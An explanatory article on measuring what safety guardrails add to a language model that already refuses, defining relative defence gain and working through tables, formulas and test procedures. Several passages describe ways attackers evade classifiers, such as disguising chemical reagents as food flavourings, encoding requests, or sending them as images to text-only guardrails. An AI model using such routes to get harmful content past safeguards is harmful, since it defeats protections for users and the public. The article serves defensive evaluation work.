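# How much a guardrail adds to a model that already refuses: measuring overlap between safety layers

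## Guardrails, built-in refusals and the scores each is given

A language model that the public can use, such as the one behind a chatbot, will receive some requests for help with malware, fraud, weapons or drug synthesis. Developers train the model to refuse these harmful requests. They also add guardrails, which are separate components that screen the user's request or the model's response and can block it.

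The target model is the language model that answers the user and that the guardrails protect. A built-in refusal is one that the target model produces itself because of its safety training. Defence in depth means using several safety layers so that one can catch what another misses. This improves safety only to the extent that the layers catch different requests. A guardrail that stops only requests the target model would have refused anyway adds cost and delay without making the system safer.

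### The path of one request

When a user asks for a walkthrough of methamphetamine synthesis, the input guardrail receives the request before the target model does. In the simplest arrangement, it reads only the text of the user's message and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Guardrails in commercial systems often read more than this. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a block.

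If the input guardrail blocks the request, the target model never answers, and the user gets a stock reply such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". If the guardrail passes the request, the target model writes a response, which may be a refusal. An output guardrail then checks that response, either once it is complete or as the model produces it.

An output guardrail can miss a harmful response if it doesn't also see the request. Anthropic's original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), paired an input classifier with an output classifier that read only the model's text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got around this by having the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which looks innocent to anyone who has not read the request. Anthropic's newer "exchange classifier" reads the request and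 response together.

When a biology classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which has weaker biological capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Developers can easily confuse a classifier block with a refusal by the model itself, because both return the stop reason "refusal", as Bricken, Murag and Grace note in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026). A separate category field names the classifier responsible, but it can be empty, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

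### Where built-in refusals come from

Developers usually train models to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, and some of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusal pairs made up only about 5% of the training mix, yet the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. A guardrail tested on plainly worded harmful requests may therefore have very little left to block.

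In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model generates replies, a scoring system grades them, and training favours those with high grades. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this stage for GPT-5. Earlier models were rewarded for refusing when they should. GPT-5's reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is. The fine-tuning stage also teaches three kinds of reply: a full answer, high-level guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. High-level guidance is hard to classify as either "refused" or "answered".

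Built-in refusals are also sensitive to phrasing. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with the older refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering question and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

Few researchers would rely on refusal training alone. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three small open models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, and caution against treating any of the methods as a reliable defence, especially where security is critical. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that they added another layer because refusal training is weak. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has high rates of harmless responses to single-turn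 harmful requests, but also ships the model with separate cyber safeguards.

### What guardrails are made of

Most guardrails are language models, often small ones, that developers fine-tune on labelled examples to classify text as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, presents an open classifier in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. A classifier's weights determine the boundary between safe and unsafe, so moving it takes work. To stop its biology classifier from blocking everyday health questions, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the training data, generated new data and retrained the classifier. The company says this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

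An operator can change the rules of a policy-reading guardrail by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a language model that takes a written policy along with each request, reasons about whether the request violates it, and gives a verdict. The drawback is expense. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the target to monitor every interaction could double the cost of running the system.

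Probes are far cheaper. As the target model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the score for a request of *n* tokens is

score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token *j*, training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system intervenes. The activations exist already, so the extra work is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini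 models. The catch is access, since only someone who can read the target model's internals can use one.

Real systems mix these types. The system Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs a probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, which then contributes to the final decision.

### The standard scores

Most guardrails produce a number and block when it exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Common evaluation scores measure different aspects of the result.

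| Score | Definition | Does it need a target model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or block rate | Share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocks | No |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks | No |
| Precision | Share of the guardrail's blocks that fall on harmful requests | No |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | No |
| AUROC | Chance that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one | No |
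| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer reaching the user | Yes |

F1 is usually the main score reported. *CHILLGuard* (2026) explains that F1 is preferred to accuracy because accuracy misleads when one class is much larger than the other. In ToxicChat, a widely used set of real chatbot prompts, about 7% of the prompts are toxic, so a guardrail that let everything through would be about 93% accurate with a recall of zero.

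F1 also has a weakness, since it changes with the proportion of harmful requests in the test set. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.92 on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, a mix closer to ordinary traffic, it wrongly flags 500 requests and its F1 drops to 0.26. F1 can also hide large differences in how often guardrails flag harmless requests. *Exstill* (2026) compares its makers' own guardrail with four public ones. Their guardrail scored within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on F1 but flagged less than half as many harmless items.

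AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But an operator has to run the system at one threshold, usually a strict one, and a system with a high AUROC can still perform poorly there. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested WildGuard, a trained text classifier, on 647 harmful requests in indirect wording. Its AUROC was 0.96, but at the threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 54% of the harmful ones.

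Unlike the other scores, attack success rate requires running a model, collecting its responses and determining which are harmful. When there are thousands of responses, another language model, called the judge, normally classifies them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), defines the judge as a function that takes a response and a harmful goal and returns true if the response meets the goal.

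Judges use quite different criteria to score responses. Karne's judge labels each response as complied, refused or deflected, and two human annotators checked its labels. Cunningham and colleagues have a judge write a marking scheme for each question, and they count a response as harmful if it earns at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. A vague, half-useful reply could count as compliance under Karne's criteria but not as harmful under Cunningham's, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how the judge scores responses.

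### Guardrails on their own

The "No" entries in the table describe how developers and reviewers normally compare guardrails. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm ran in partnership with NVIDIA, is typical. It includes a diagram of the full path from user to input guardrail to language model to output guardrail and back, but it tests only the input guardrail. Every guardrail classified the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, a set built to expose guardrails that overreact to alarming words. Where a guardrail's template had a slot for the assistant's response, the testers left it empty. They ranked the guardrails by average F1 and separately reported recall, latency and the share of safe content allowed through. The test included no target model, so the results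 don't show which of the harmful prompts a model would have answered.

Other evaluations also score guardrails against fixed labels. HaloGuard 1.0's developers report an average F1 of 90.9 for the smaller version and 92.1 for the larger across seven sets of labelled prompts. *GLiGuard* (2026) calls averaged F1 on such sets the standard protocol. *TRACE* (2026) scores 18 guardrails on models' written reasoning and final responses as well as on prompts, but it still measures error rates and F1 against fixed labels.

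There are decent reasons to test guardrails separately from the target model. A guardrail's developer does not know which model a customer will put behind it, target models change every few months, and a fixed set of labelled prompts lets anyone compare twenty guardrails in an afternoon. But block rate and F1 measure only the guardrail, and the harm it prevents also depends on the target model. Cunningham and colleagues instead had people attack the guarded model as a whole and counted the attacks that got harmful answers out.

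### Four outcomes for a harmful request

In Wang and colleagues' formal statement, an attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows the interaction and the model still produces a harmful response, so either layer can stop it alone. Any harmful request therefore falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the guardrail blocks the interaction and whether the target model would produce a harmful response without the guardrail.

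| | Target model would refuse | Target model would answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardrail blocks** | Redundant block: no harm, with or without the guardrail | Harm prevented |
| **Guardrail passes** | Built-in refusal: no harm, with or without the guardrail | Leak: the harmful answer reaches the user |

The guardrail's contribution is what would change for the user if it were removed. Removal makes no substantive difference in the left-hand column, because the user still gets a refusal from the model. Leaks reach the user with or without the guardrail. Removal exposes the user to a harmful answer only in the top right cell, where the guardrail blocks a request that the model would have answered. Karne also concludes that a guardrail adds nothing when it catches a request the model would refuse anyway.

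That slightly undervalues redundant blocks. When an input guardrail stops a request early, the target model doesn't have to run. Models also sample their responses with some randomness, so one that refuses a request today may answer it on the next attempt, and the block would then no longer be redundant. Karne allows for this by drawing eight responses to each request and treating the request as answered if the model complies at least once. The top right cell also needs a qualification, because in systems that hand blocked requests to a weaker model, a block prevents only the harm that the weaker model could not also enable.

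Standalone scores add the two cells of the top row together, so they don't show how many of the blocked requests the model would have refused anyway. Of Karne's 647 requests in their original wording, Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 60 under the eight-response rule. A guardrail that blocked 90% of the 647 would let about 65 through. Those 65 could include all 60 that the model answers, so that the guardrail prevents no harmful answers, or none of the 60, so that it prevents them all. Distinguishing these cases requires a count of the top right cell, which holds the requests that the guardrail blocks and the model answers. Dividing that count by the number of requests the model answers without a guardrail gives the relative defence gain.

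## Calculating what a guardrail adds to a model that already refuses

The general formula for the relative defence gain uses the attack success rates of the target model alone, ASR₀, and of the guarded system, ASR₁:

relative defence gain = (ASR₀ − ASR₁) / ASR₀

If the model alone gives harmful answers to 10% of a set of harmful requests, and the guarded system gives them to 6%, the gain is a 40% reduction in harmful answers.

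This is the ordinary relative reduction, which epidemiologists also use to calculate vaccine efficacy from the shares of unvaccinated and vaccinated people who fall ill. Guardrail research has no settled name for it, and usage varies. A blog post by zihaoliu, *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, reports a 63% "relative reduction in attack success", but measures it against native prompting and a rival guardrail, so the baseline isn't a bare model. *ASGuard* (2025), which presents a defence that scales a model's activations, reports the fall in percentage points. It also divides the improvement in a safety score by the room left for improvement, which has the same form as the relative gain.

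ASR₁ describes the guarded system as a whole, so if an operator installs two guardrails at once, the gain measures their combined effect. Antar, Huan and Banovic criticize evaluations that run a model with and without its guardrails because such tests give little insight into what each guardrail contributes.

### Why the gain is a block rate

Suppose a test has N harmful requests and the target model alone answers A of them, so that ASR₀ = A/N. Now add a guardrail that can only block, and keep the requests and the model's responses exactly as they were. The guardrail can't create a harmful answer. It can only remove some of the A that already exist. Say it blocks K of them. The other A − K are leaks, so ASR₁ = (A − K)/N, and

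gain = [A/N − (A − K)/N] ÷ (A/N) = K/A

The gain is therefore the guardrail's block rate on the requests the model answered. Measuring it takes little compute, because a tester can run the target model once and then run the guardrail only on the requests that drew a harmful answer.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a very similar measure for output guardrails, called "residual risk". The verbal definition is the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it, which would be ASR₁. The equation is the probability that the guardrail accepts an output given that the output is harmful, which is one minus the gain. In the example above, the verbal definition gives 6% and the equation gives 60%, so readers need to know which one a report uses.

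The overall block rate mixes the gain with a second figure:

block rate = ASR₀ × (block rate on answered requests) + (1 − ASR₀) × (block rate on refused requests)

This is a weighted average, and the target model's refusal rate determines the weights. When the model refuses 90% of the test set, the gain has a weight of 0.1. If a guardrail went from stopping none of the answered requests to stopping all of them, its block rate would rise by only ten percentage points.

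Published work often supplies one half of what the calculation needs. Guardrail benchmarks give a block rate. Jailbreak studies tend to give ASR₀, because, as Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, earlier evaluations tested only the model and neglected the filters around it. Putting the two figures together gives a range for the gain. In the worst case, every request the guardrail misses is one the model answers, so

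gain ≥ 1 − (1 − block rate) / ASR₀

If a guardrail blocks 84% of the test set and the model answers half of it, the gain must be at least 68%. If the model answers only 10%, the lower bound is −60%, so the gain could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The same benchmark score is therefore fairly informative about a guardrail in front of a permissive model, but almost useless when the model refuses most of the set.

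### A worked example

A tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a target model, which answers 100 and refuses 900. The tester then runs a guardrail on the same requests.

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guardrail blocks** | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| **Guardrail passes** | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The guardrail reduces attack success only from 10% to 6%, because it blocks 40 of the 100 requests the model answers, a gain of 40%, and lets the other 60 through. Its overall block rate is 84%, which would look respectable in a benchmark, but that rate mostly reflects requests the model already refuses. There are nine times as many of those, and the guardrail blocks 89% of them. Of its 840 blocks, 800, or about 95%, are redundant.

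Counting refusals in the running system also overstates what the guardrail adds. An input guardrail acts first, so it gets credit for every request that both layers would have stopped. In this example, users would see 940 refusals, 840 from the guardrail and 100 from the model, so the guardrail appears responsible for 89% of them. Without it, the model would still have refused 900, so the guardrail adds only 40.

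Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured this share of refusals in real systems. They caution that it divides up the refusals a system emits and does not measure the harm prevented. They put WildGuard in front of two open models that accept both text and images, and sent 100 encoded attacks in each condition. When WildGuard received the attacks as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 of them and the models refused another 34 to 44. When it received the plain request behind each encoding, it blocked 98, and the models' own refusals dropped to about one because hardly any requests reached them.

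### Little harm to prevent, or shared misses

A guardrail can add little because the target model already refuses most attacks. The fall in attack success, in percentage points, cannot exceed ASR₀. In the worked example, even a perfect guardrail would lower attack success by only ten points, and on a model that answers 1% of the test set, it would lower it by only one.

A guardrail can also add little because it misses the same requests as the model. Comparing the gain with the overall block rate shows whether this is happening. If the guardrail's misses were independent of the model's, it would miss 16% of the answered requests, the same share as in the whole set. That would leave 16 leaks in 1,000, an attack success rate of 1.6%, and the gain would equal the block rate of 84%. The actual attack success rate is 6%, nearly four times as high. A gain below the block rate means that the guardrail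 does worse than its average on the requests the model answers, which are the ones where it is needed.

The example contains both problems, and the points can be split between them. The guardrail had ten points to remove. With independent misses it would have removed 8.4, and it removed 4, so correlation cost 4.4 points. In statistical terms, the 4.4 points are the covariance between "the guardrail misses" and "the model answers":

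ASR₁ = ASR₀ × (1 − block rate) + covariance

The covariance can be negative, in which case the gain is higher than the block rate. A guardrail that blocked all 100 answered requests and 740 of the refused ones would also have a block rate of 84%, but its gain would be 100%.

It is tempting to take the redundant blocks as the evidence of correlation, since 95% sounds damning. But with independent misses, the guardrail would have blocked 756 of the refused requests and 84 of the answered ones, and 90% of its blocks would still have been redundant. Under independence, blocks fall on refused requests in the same proportion as refused requests occur in the test set, so a model that refuses 99% of the set makes 99% of such a guardrail's blocks redundant. In general,

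redundant share = 1 − (ASR₀ × gain) / block rate

The redundant share rises only from 90% to 95% while leaks rise from 16 to 60. It is therefore a poor way to detect correlation, and can't be used to detect it at all without ASR₀.

The two causes also call for different responses. If the misses are correlated, a different guardrail with the same block rate might prevent twice as much harm. If ASR₀ is already tiny, no guardrail can change the result much on that test set, so it may be more useful to find requests that the model does answer.

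### Absolute and relative gain

The absolute gain, in percentage points, is ASR₀ − ASR₁, which equals ASR₀ multiplied by the relative gain. Here is the absolute gain that a relative gain of 40% gives for three target models.

| ASR₀ | ASR₁ | Absolute gain | Harmful answers prevented per 100,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20 points | 20,000 |
| 10% | 6% | 4 points | 4,000 |
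| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 points | 400 |

An operator deciding whether a guardrail is worth adding needs the absolute gain and an estimate of how many harmful requests the system receives. The relative gain is better for judging how well the guardrail covers the model's failures. The two measures can rank guardrails in opposite orders. A guardrail that cuts a permissive model's attack success rate from 50% to 30% has an absolute gain of 20 points and a relative gain of 40%. Another that cuts a stricter model's rate from 5% to 1% has an absolute gain of 4 points but a relative gain of 80%. Anyone who reports one of these gains should also report ASR₀, so that readers can calculate the other.

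The relative gain still depends on the model, even after dividing by ASR₀. Suppose a model answers 200 requests out of 1,000 and the guardrail blocks 140 of those, a gain of 70%. After retraining, the model also refuses 100 of the requests that the guardrail was already blocking. It now answers 100 requests and the guardrail blocks 40 of them, so the gain drops to 40%. The guardrail hasn't changed and 60 requests still leak through, but the gain is lower because 100 of the guardrail's blocks have become redundant.

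The relative gain is undefined when ASR₀ is zero and unreliable when it is near zero. If the model answered three requests, a guardrail that only blocks must score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so one judge's verdict on one response can change the result by about 33 percentage points.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' results show how misleading the relative gain can be when a model already refuses most harmful requests. They sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, without a guardrail, and the attack success rate was 3% for requests sent as text and 6% for pictures of the same text. Llama Guard 3, Meta's text classifier, blocked 81 of the text requests, and the rate went from 3% to 2%. It reads only text, so it blocked none of the picture requests, but the rate still went from 6% to 4%. The relative gain is 33% in both cases, even though the guardrail blocked nothing in the second.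 Because it passed every picture request unchanged, the fall from 6% to 4% must come from variation in the model's responses or in the judge's verdicts.

The same sort of variation has little effect on the relative gain when the baseline is higher. On Pixtral-12B, attack success with the picture requests was 60% without a guardrail, and 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails. The relative gains are about plus and minus 2%, as expected from a guardrail that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues call the rates on Qwen3-VL-8B "floor-bound" and report the share of requests blocked instead. That is reasonable for a study of what guardrails can read, but the share blocked is a standalone score, so it doesn't measure how much harm the blocks prevent.

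### When counting blocks gives the wrong answer

The identity between gain and block rate holds only if the guardrail does nothing but block and both sides of the comparison use the same requests and responses. If either condition fails, ASR₁ has to be measured by running the guarded system.

The conditions fail when an evaluation gives the guardrail a different text from the one the attacker sends. Zhang and colleagues trace this mistake to released evaluation code in which a single prompt field feeds every stage of the defence. When that field holds the plain request, the guardrail reads what the attacker's encoding is meant to hide. In the WildGuard test described above, this lowered attack success from between 25% and 48% to 1%. A gain calculated from those blocks would not apply to a deployed guardrail, which receives only the encoded version.

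Guardrails that rewrite the prompt or the response are another exception. SemanticSmooth has the model answer several paraphrases of a request and then takes a majority vote. Such a defence can lead to a refusal without blocking the request, because the model has responded to different words. Zhang and colleagues also examined how access to the plain request improved the results of ECSO, a defence that re-checks the model's answer with the help of an image caption and can generate a new one. The whole improvement came from the stage that regenerates the answer, not the stage that judges harm, so somebody counting verdicts of "harmful" would have missed it.

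Resampled responses cause a milder problem. If the tester runs the model once alone and once behind the guardrail, some requests will get different answers by chance. For an input guardrail whose decisions don't vary, the identity still holds on average, in a weighted form. If the model answers request *i* with probability pᵢ, and gᵢ is 1 when the guardrail blocks that request and 0 when it does not, then the gain to expect over many runs is

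Σ pᵢgᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Requests that the model answers more often therefore count for more. Suppose the model answers one request 80% of the time and another 10% of the time. A guardrail that blocks only the second has a block rate of 50% but an expected gain of 0.1/0.9, or 11%.

Output guardrails are harder to treat this way, because each new response may get a different verdict. The result also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Under Karne's eight-response rule, an output guardrail has to catch every complying response among the eight. If all eight comply and it catches seven, the request still counts as a leak, even though the guardrail blocked 88% of the individual responses.

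The identity also fails when attackers prepare fresh attacks for each system. An attacker working against the bare model will stop at the first wording that gets an answer, while one working against the guarded system will keep going until a wording gets past both layers, as attackers did when they had Claude refer to reagents as food flavourings. The two attack success rates then come from different sets of requests, so there is no common set of answered requests on which to count blocks. The formula for the gain still works if the attackers had similar skill and time on both sides, but it now measures how much the guardrail reduces the success of attackers who are trying to get around it. That figure can be far lower than the gain on fixed requests. WildGuard blocked all 100 of Zhang and colleagues' harmful requests when they arrived as text, but an attacker could reduce that number to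 zero by sending the requests as pictures of the words.

### Negative gains

A guardrail that only blocks can't have a negative gain on fixed requests and responses, because K/A can't fall below zero. Negative values still appear in practice, and the simplest explanation is chance, as with the guardrail that appeared to raise Pixtral's attack success from 60% to 61%.

Some negative gains reflect real damage. A guardrail that paraphrases requests may remove the alarming phrase that would have made the model refuse. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's o3 answered the more neutral of two requests for the same pyrotechnic details. Suppose that in the 1,000-request example, a paraphrasing guardrail leads the model to refuse 30 of the 100 requests it used to answer and to answer 50 that it used to refuse. Attack success rises from 10% to 12%, so the gain is −20%.

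Sending blocked requests to a fallback model can have the same effect if that model refuses less than the first. In the worked example, the guardrail blocks 840 requests. If the fallback model gave harmful answers to 10% of those, it would add 84 harmful answers to the 60 leaks. Attack success would be 14.4% and the gain −44%, mostly because redundant blocks sent the fallback model requests that the first model would have refused. A less capable fallback model, such as the one Anthropic uses for biology, reduces this danger to the extent that its answers are less useful to an attacker.

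Developers can also produce a negative gain by relaxing the model's built-in refusals when they install the guardrail, perhaps to reduce refusals of harmless questions. The comparison then covers two changes, and to separate them the tester must also measure the relaxed model without the guardrail. If the original model answers 10% of the requests, the relaxed model 30%, and the relaxed model with the guardrail 12%, then the guardrail has a gain of 60% over the relaxed model, but the two changes together have a gain of −20% over the original.

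Negative gains can also distort averages across models. The highest possible gain is 100%, but the lowest is −(1 − ASR₀)/ASR₀, which is −900% for a model that answers 10% of the test set and −9,900% for one that answers 1%. One bad result on a strict model can therefore outweigh good results on several permissive ones. If the models received the same number of requests, it is safer to add up the harmful answers with and without the guardrail and calculate one gain from the totals, though permissive models will then dominate the result.

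## Running the test so that the result can be trusted

A test of relative defence gain starts with the target model, because the tester needs to know which requests it answers before judging the guardrail. The order of work is:

1. Run the target model without guardrails on a set of harmful requests, several times per request, and save every response.
2. Label the responses, so that each request counts as answered or refused.
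3. Run the guardrail on the same requests, at a threshold that blocks a known share of harmless ones.
4. Sort the requests into the four outcomes and calculate the gain.
5. Put an interval around it.

### The run without guardrails

A model behind a commercial API may already have a guardrail that the tester didn't install. When Zhang and colleagues sent one type of encoded attack to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's filter returned an empty reply to 82–93% of the prompts. The attack success rate was near zero before the researchers added any defence, so a defence could hardly lower it further.

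At least one evaluation counted empty replies as refusals. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which compares 79 models, also counts provider-level blocks and API errors as refusals. This is fine for describing what an API user would get, but it attributes to the model refusals it never made, and an API error is not a safety measure. It is better to log empty replies and errors separately from refusals, or to run an open model on the tester's own hardware.

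The baseline can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues found that attack success under the same conditions drifted by up to 10 points between collection campaigns, which is more than some guardrails reduce it. For a guardrail that only blocks, the tester can avoid this by storing and reusing the baseline responses.

### One sample or several

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels across runs. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labeling by the judge.

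For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response gave the same label as the full set of samples 92.5% of the time. The model fully complied in only about 6% of its responses, so wrong labels on 7.5% of the prompts could change much of the set of prompts counted as answered. In all four models, labels were also less stable for prompts with higher compliance rates, and the guardrail's gain depends on those prompts.

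Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten when pooling across temperatures. These numbers are meant to capture the model's usual behaviour. Karne's rule counts a request as answered if any of eight responses complies, which is closer to what a persistent attacker could get. A request that the model answers 10% of the time has a 57% chance of counting as answered under that rule, compared with 10% with one sample. The rule therefore counts many requests that the model nearly always refuses as answered, and the guardrail's measured gain can rise or fall depending on how well it handles them. The tester should match the number of samples to the number of attempts an attacker could make, use the deployed system's temperature, and report both the number of samples and the temperature.

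The measured gain also depends on what the answered requests are about, so their topics are worth checking. In Larsen's data the model complied with 45.9% of copyright-related requests, so these probably made up most of what it answered. A guardrail built to stop weapons or malware requests may correctly let them through, and its gain would then be low even if it does its job well.

### Refusal or harmfulness as the label

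The easiest way to label a response is to search it for phrases such as "I cannot" and count everything else as an answer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared this method and seven other automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. The attack success rate for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. One of the researchers also read every response and judged 48 harmful.

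Phrase matching found 41 of the 48 but also counted 27 responses that the human reader had not. If a guardrail blocked all 41 and none of the 27, its measured gain would be 60% (41 of 68), even though it had blocked every harmful answer that phrase matching found.

An evaluator can also get the attack success rate roughly right while counting the wrong responses as successes. OpenAI's moderation classifier counted 58 successes, close to the 48 in the human labels, but only 13 of its 58 were among those 48. Many of the others were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The guardrail's gain depends on which requests the model answered, so a plausible total is not enough. The human labels come from a single annotator, and another might label some responses differently, but hardly enough to close a gap of that size.

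Harmfulness is the better label because an attack succeeds when a harmful answer reaches the user. The result still depends on which scores count as harmful. On a judge's scale of 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. Some responses also refuse and then partly answer. Zhang and colleagues used separate judges for harm and refusal, and 259 of 5,000 responses received both labels. The tester needs to set the score threshold and decide how to count these mixed responses before seeing the guardrail's results.

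Judges are inconsistent too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same 100 responses in two runs, yet Zhang and colleagues' judge changed its verdict on three to seven of them. Labelling each stored response once and using that label for both sides of the comparison prevents this inconsistency from affecting the measured gain.

The judge should also be a different model from the guardrail. Llama Guard, itself a guardrail, was the classifier used most often to judge attacks in the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. If the same classifier, with the same input and threshold, both labels the responses and screens them, it will block everything it labels harmful and score a gain of 100%. Wan and colleagues advise checking the judge against a small set of human labels. That set should include some responses that the judge labeled as refusals, because any harmful responses it missed will be among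 them.

### The full test set or only answered requests

After labelling the requests, the tester can drop the refused ones and run the guardrail only on the rest. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, report results with and without this filtering. Their defence uses language model agents to compare prompts and responses with a library of known jailbreaks. They tested it and two other guardrails on about 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model chosen for its weak built-in protection. They then repeated the test on only the prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from the model. An automated evaluator gave each response a refusal score and a jailbreak score between 0 and 1, and they kept prompts whose responses scored below 0.6 for refusal and at least 0.6 for jailbreak.

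| Guardrail | Detected, all prompts | Detected, only prompts that drew unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 45.5% |

If the system blocks whatever a guardrail detects, the right-hand column is the relative defence gain on this model. GuardrailAgent's misses nearly double, from 6.1% to 11.5%, although the change in the table looks small. OpenAI Moderation improves, so filtering doesn't make the test harder for every guardrail. The ranking stays the same here, but the gap between the bottom two shrinks from 32 points to 19.

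Chang and colleagues give two other figures that can be used to estimate the size of the filtered set. On the full set, 4.9% of prompts got past GuardrailAgent's input stage and drew an unsafe response, while 13.7% of the filtered set got past that stage. If the same evaluator produced both figures, the filtered set held roughly 500 prompts.

Filtering saves a lot of guardrail runs and shows the gain directly. But the filtered set alone doesn't give the model's attack success rate, the absolute gain or the number of redundant blocks, so the tester should report how many requests the filter removed. The set is also specific to one target model. A new version will answer different requests, so the tester has to filter again.

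### The guardrail's threshold

A guardrail can reach a gain of 100% by blocking everything. With Pixtral-12B as the target model and both guardrails at their standard settings, WildGuard had a gain of 100% on Zhang and colleagues' plainly worded requests, and Llama Guard 3 had a gain of 80%. But WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests, while Llama Guard 3 blocked one, so the gains alone don't show which guardrail is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

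Karne set each guardrail's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, and kept it there for the rest of the study. With 10,000 prompts, the 1% is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Small sets are much less reliable. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies. Jev was tuned to a limit of 10% refusals on harmless prompts, but it refused 14% of the held-out harmless prompts.

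The false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless request. On a set of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 instead of 13. Testers should therefore describe the prompts they used when they report a false positive rate, and ideally those prompts should resemble the traffic that the system will receive. If a guardrail returns only a verdict and no score, the tester can't set its false positive rate to a chosen value and should report the rate it has.

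### Recording where each request stopped

Cognetti and Krishnamachari put Jev in front of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and recorded whether each prompt was blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. Their input filter blocked any prompt with a harmfulness score of at least 0.5. A second version blocked prompts scoring at least 0.9, let those below 0.3 through, and checked the model's answers to the rest. These are the results for 720 harmful prompts.

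| Ending | Model alone | Input filter | Input filter with selective output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked at input | – | 698 | 661 |
| Refused by the model | 193 | 5 | 12 |
| Blocked at output | – | – | 7 |
| Answered | 527 | 17 | 40 |

Jev, the input filter, blocked 698 prompts. Of these blocks, 188 were redundant because the model would have refused the prompts anyway, so the model's own refusals fell from 193 to 5. The other 510 blocks stopped an answer, a gain of 96.8% on the 527 prompts the model answered without the filter. The overall block rate was 96.9%, so Jev missed the prompts this model answered about as often as it missed prompts in the whole set. The same gain could be calculated from a log that recorded only "refused" or "answered", but that log wouldn't show how many refusals had moved from the model to the filter.

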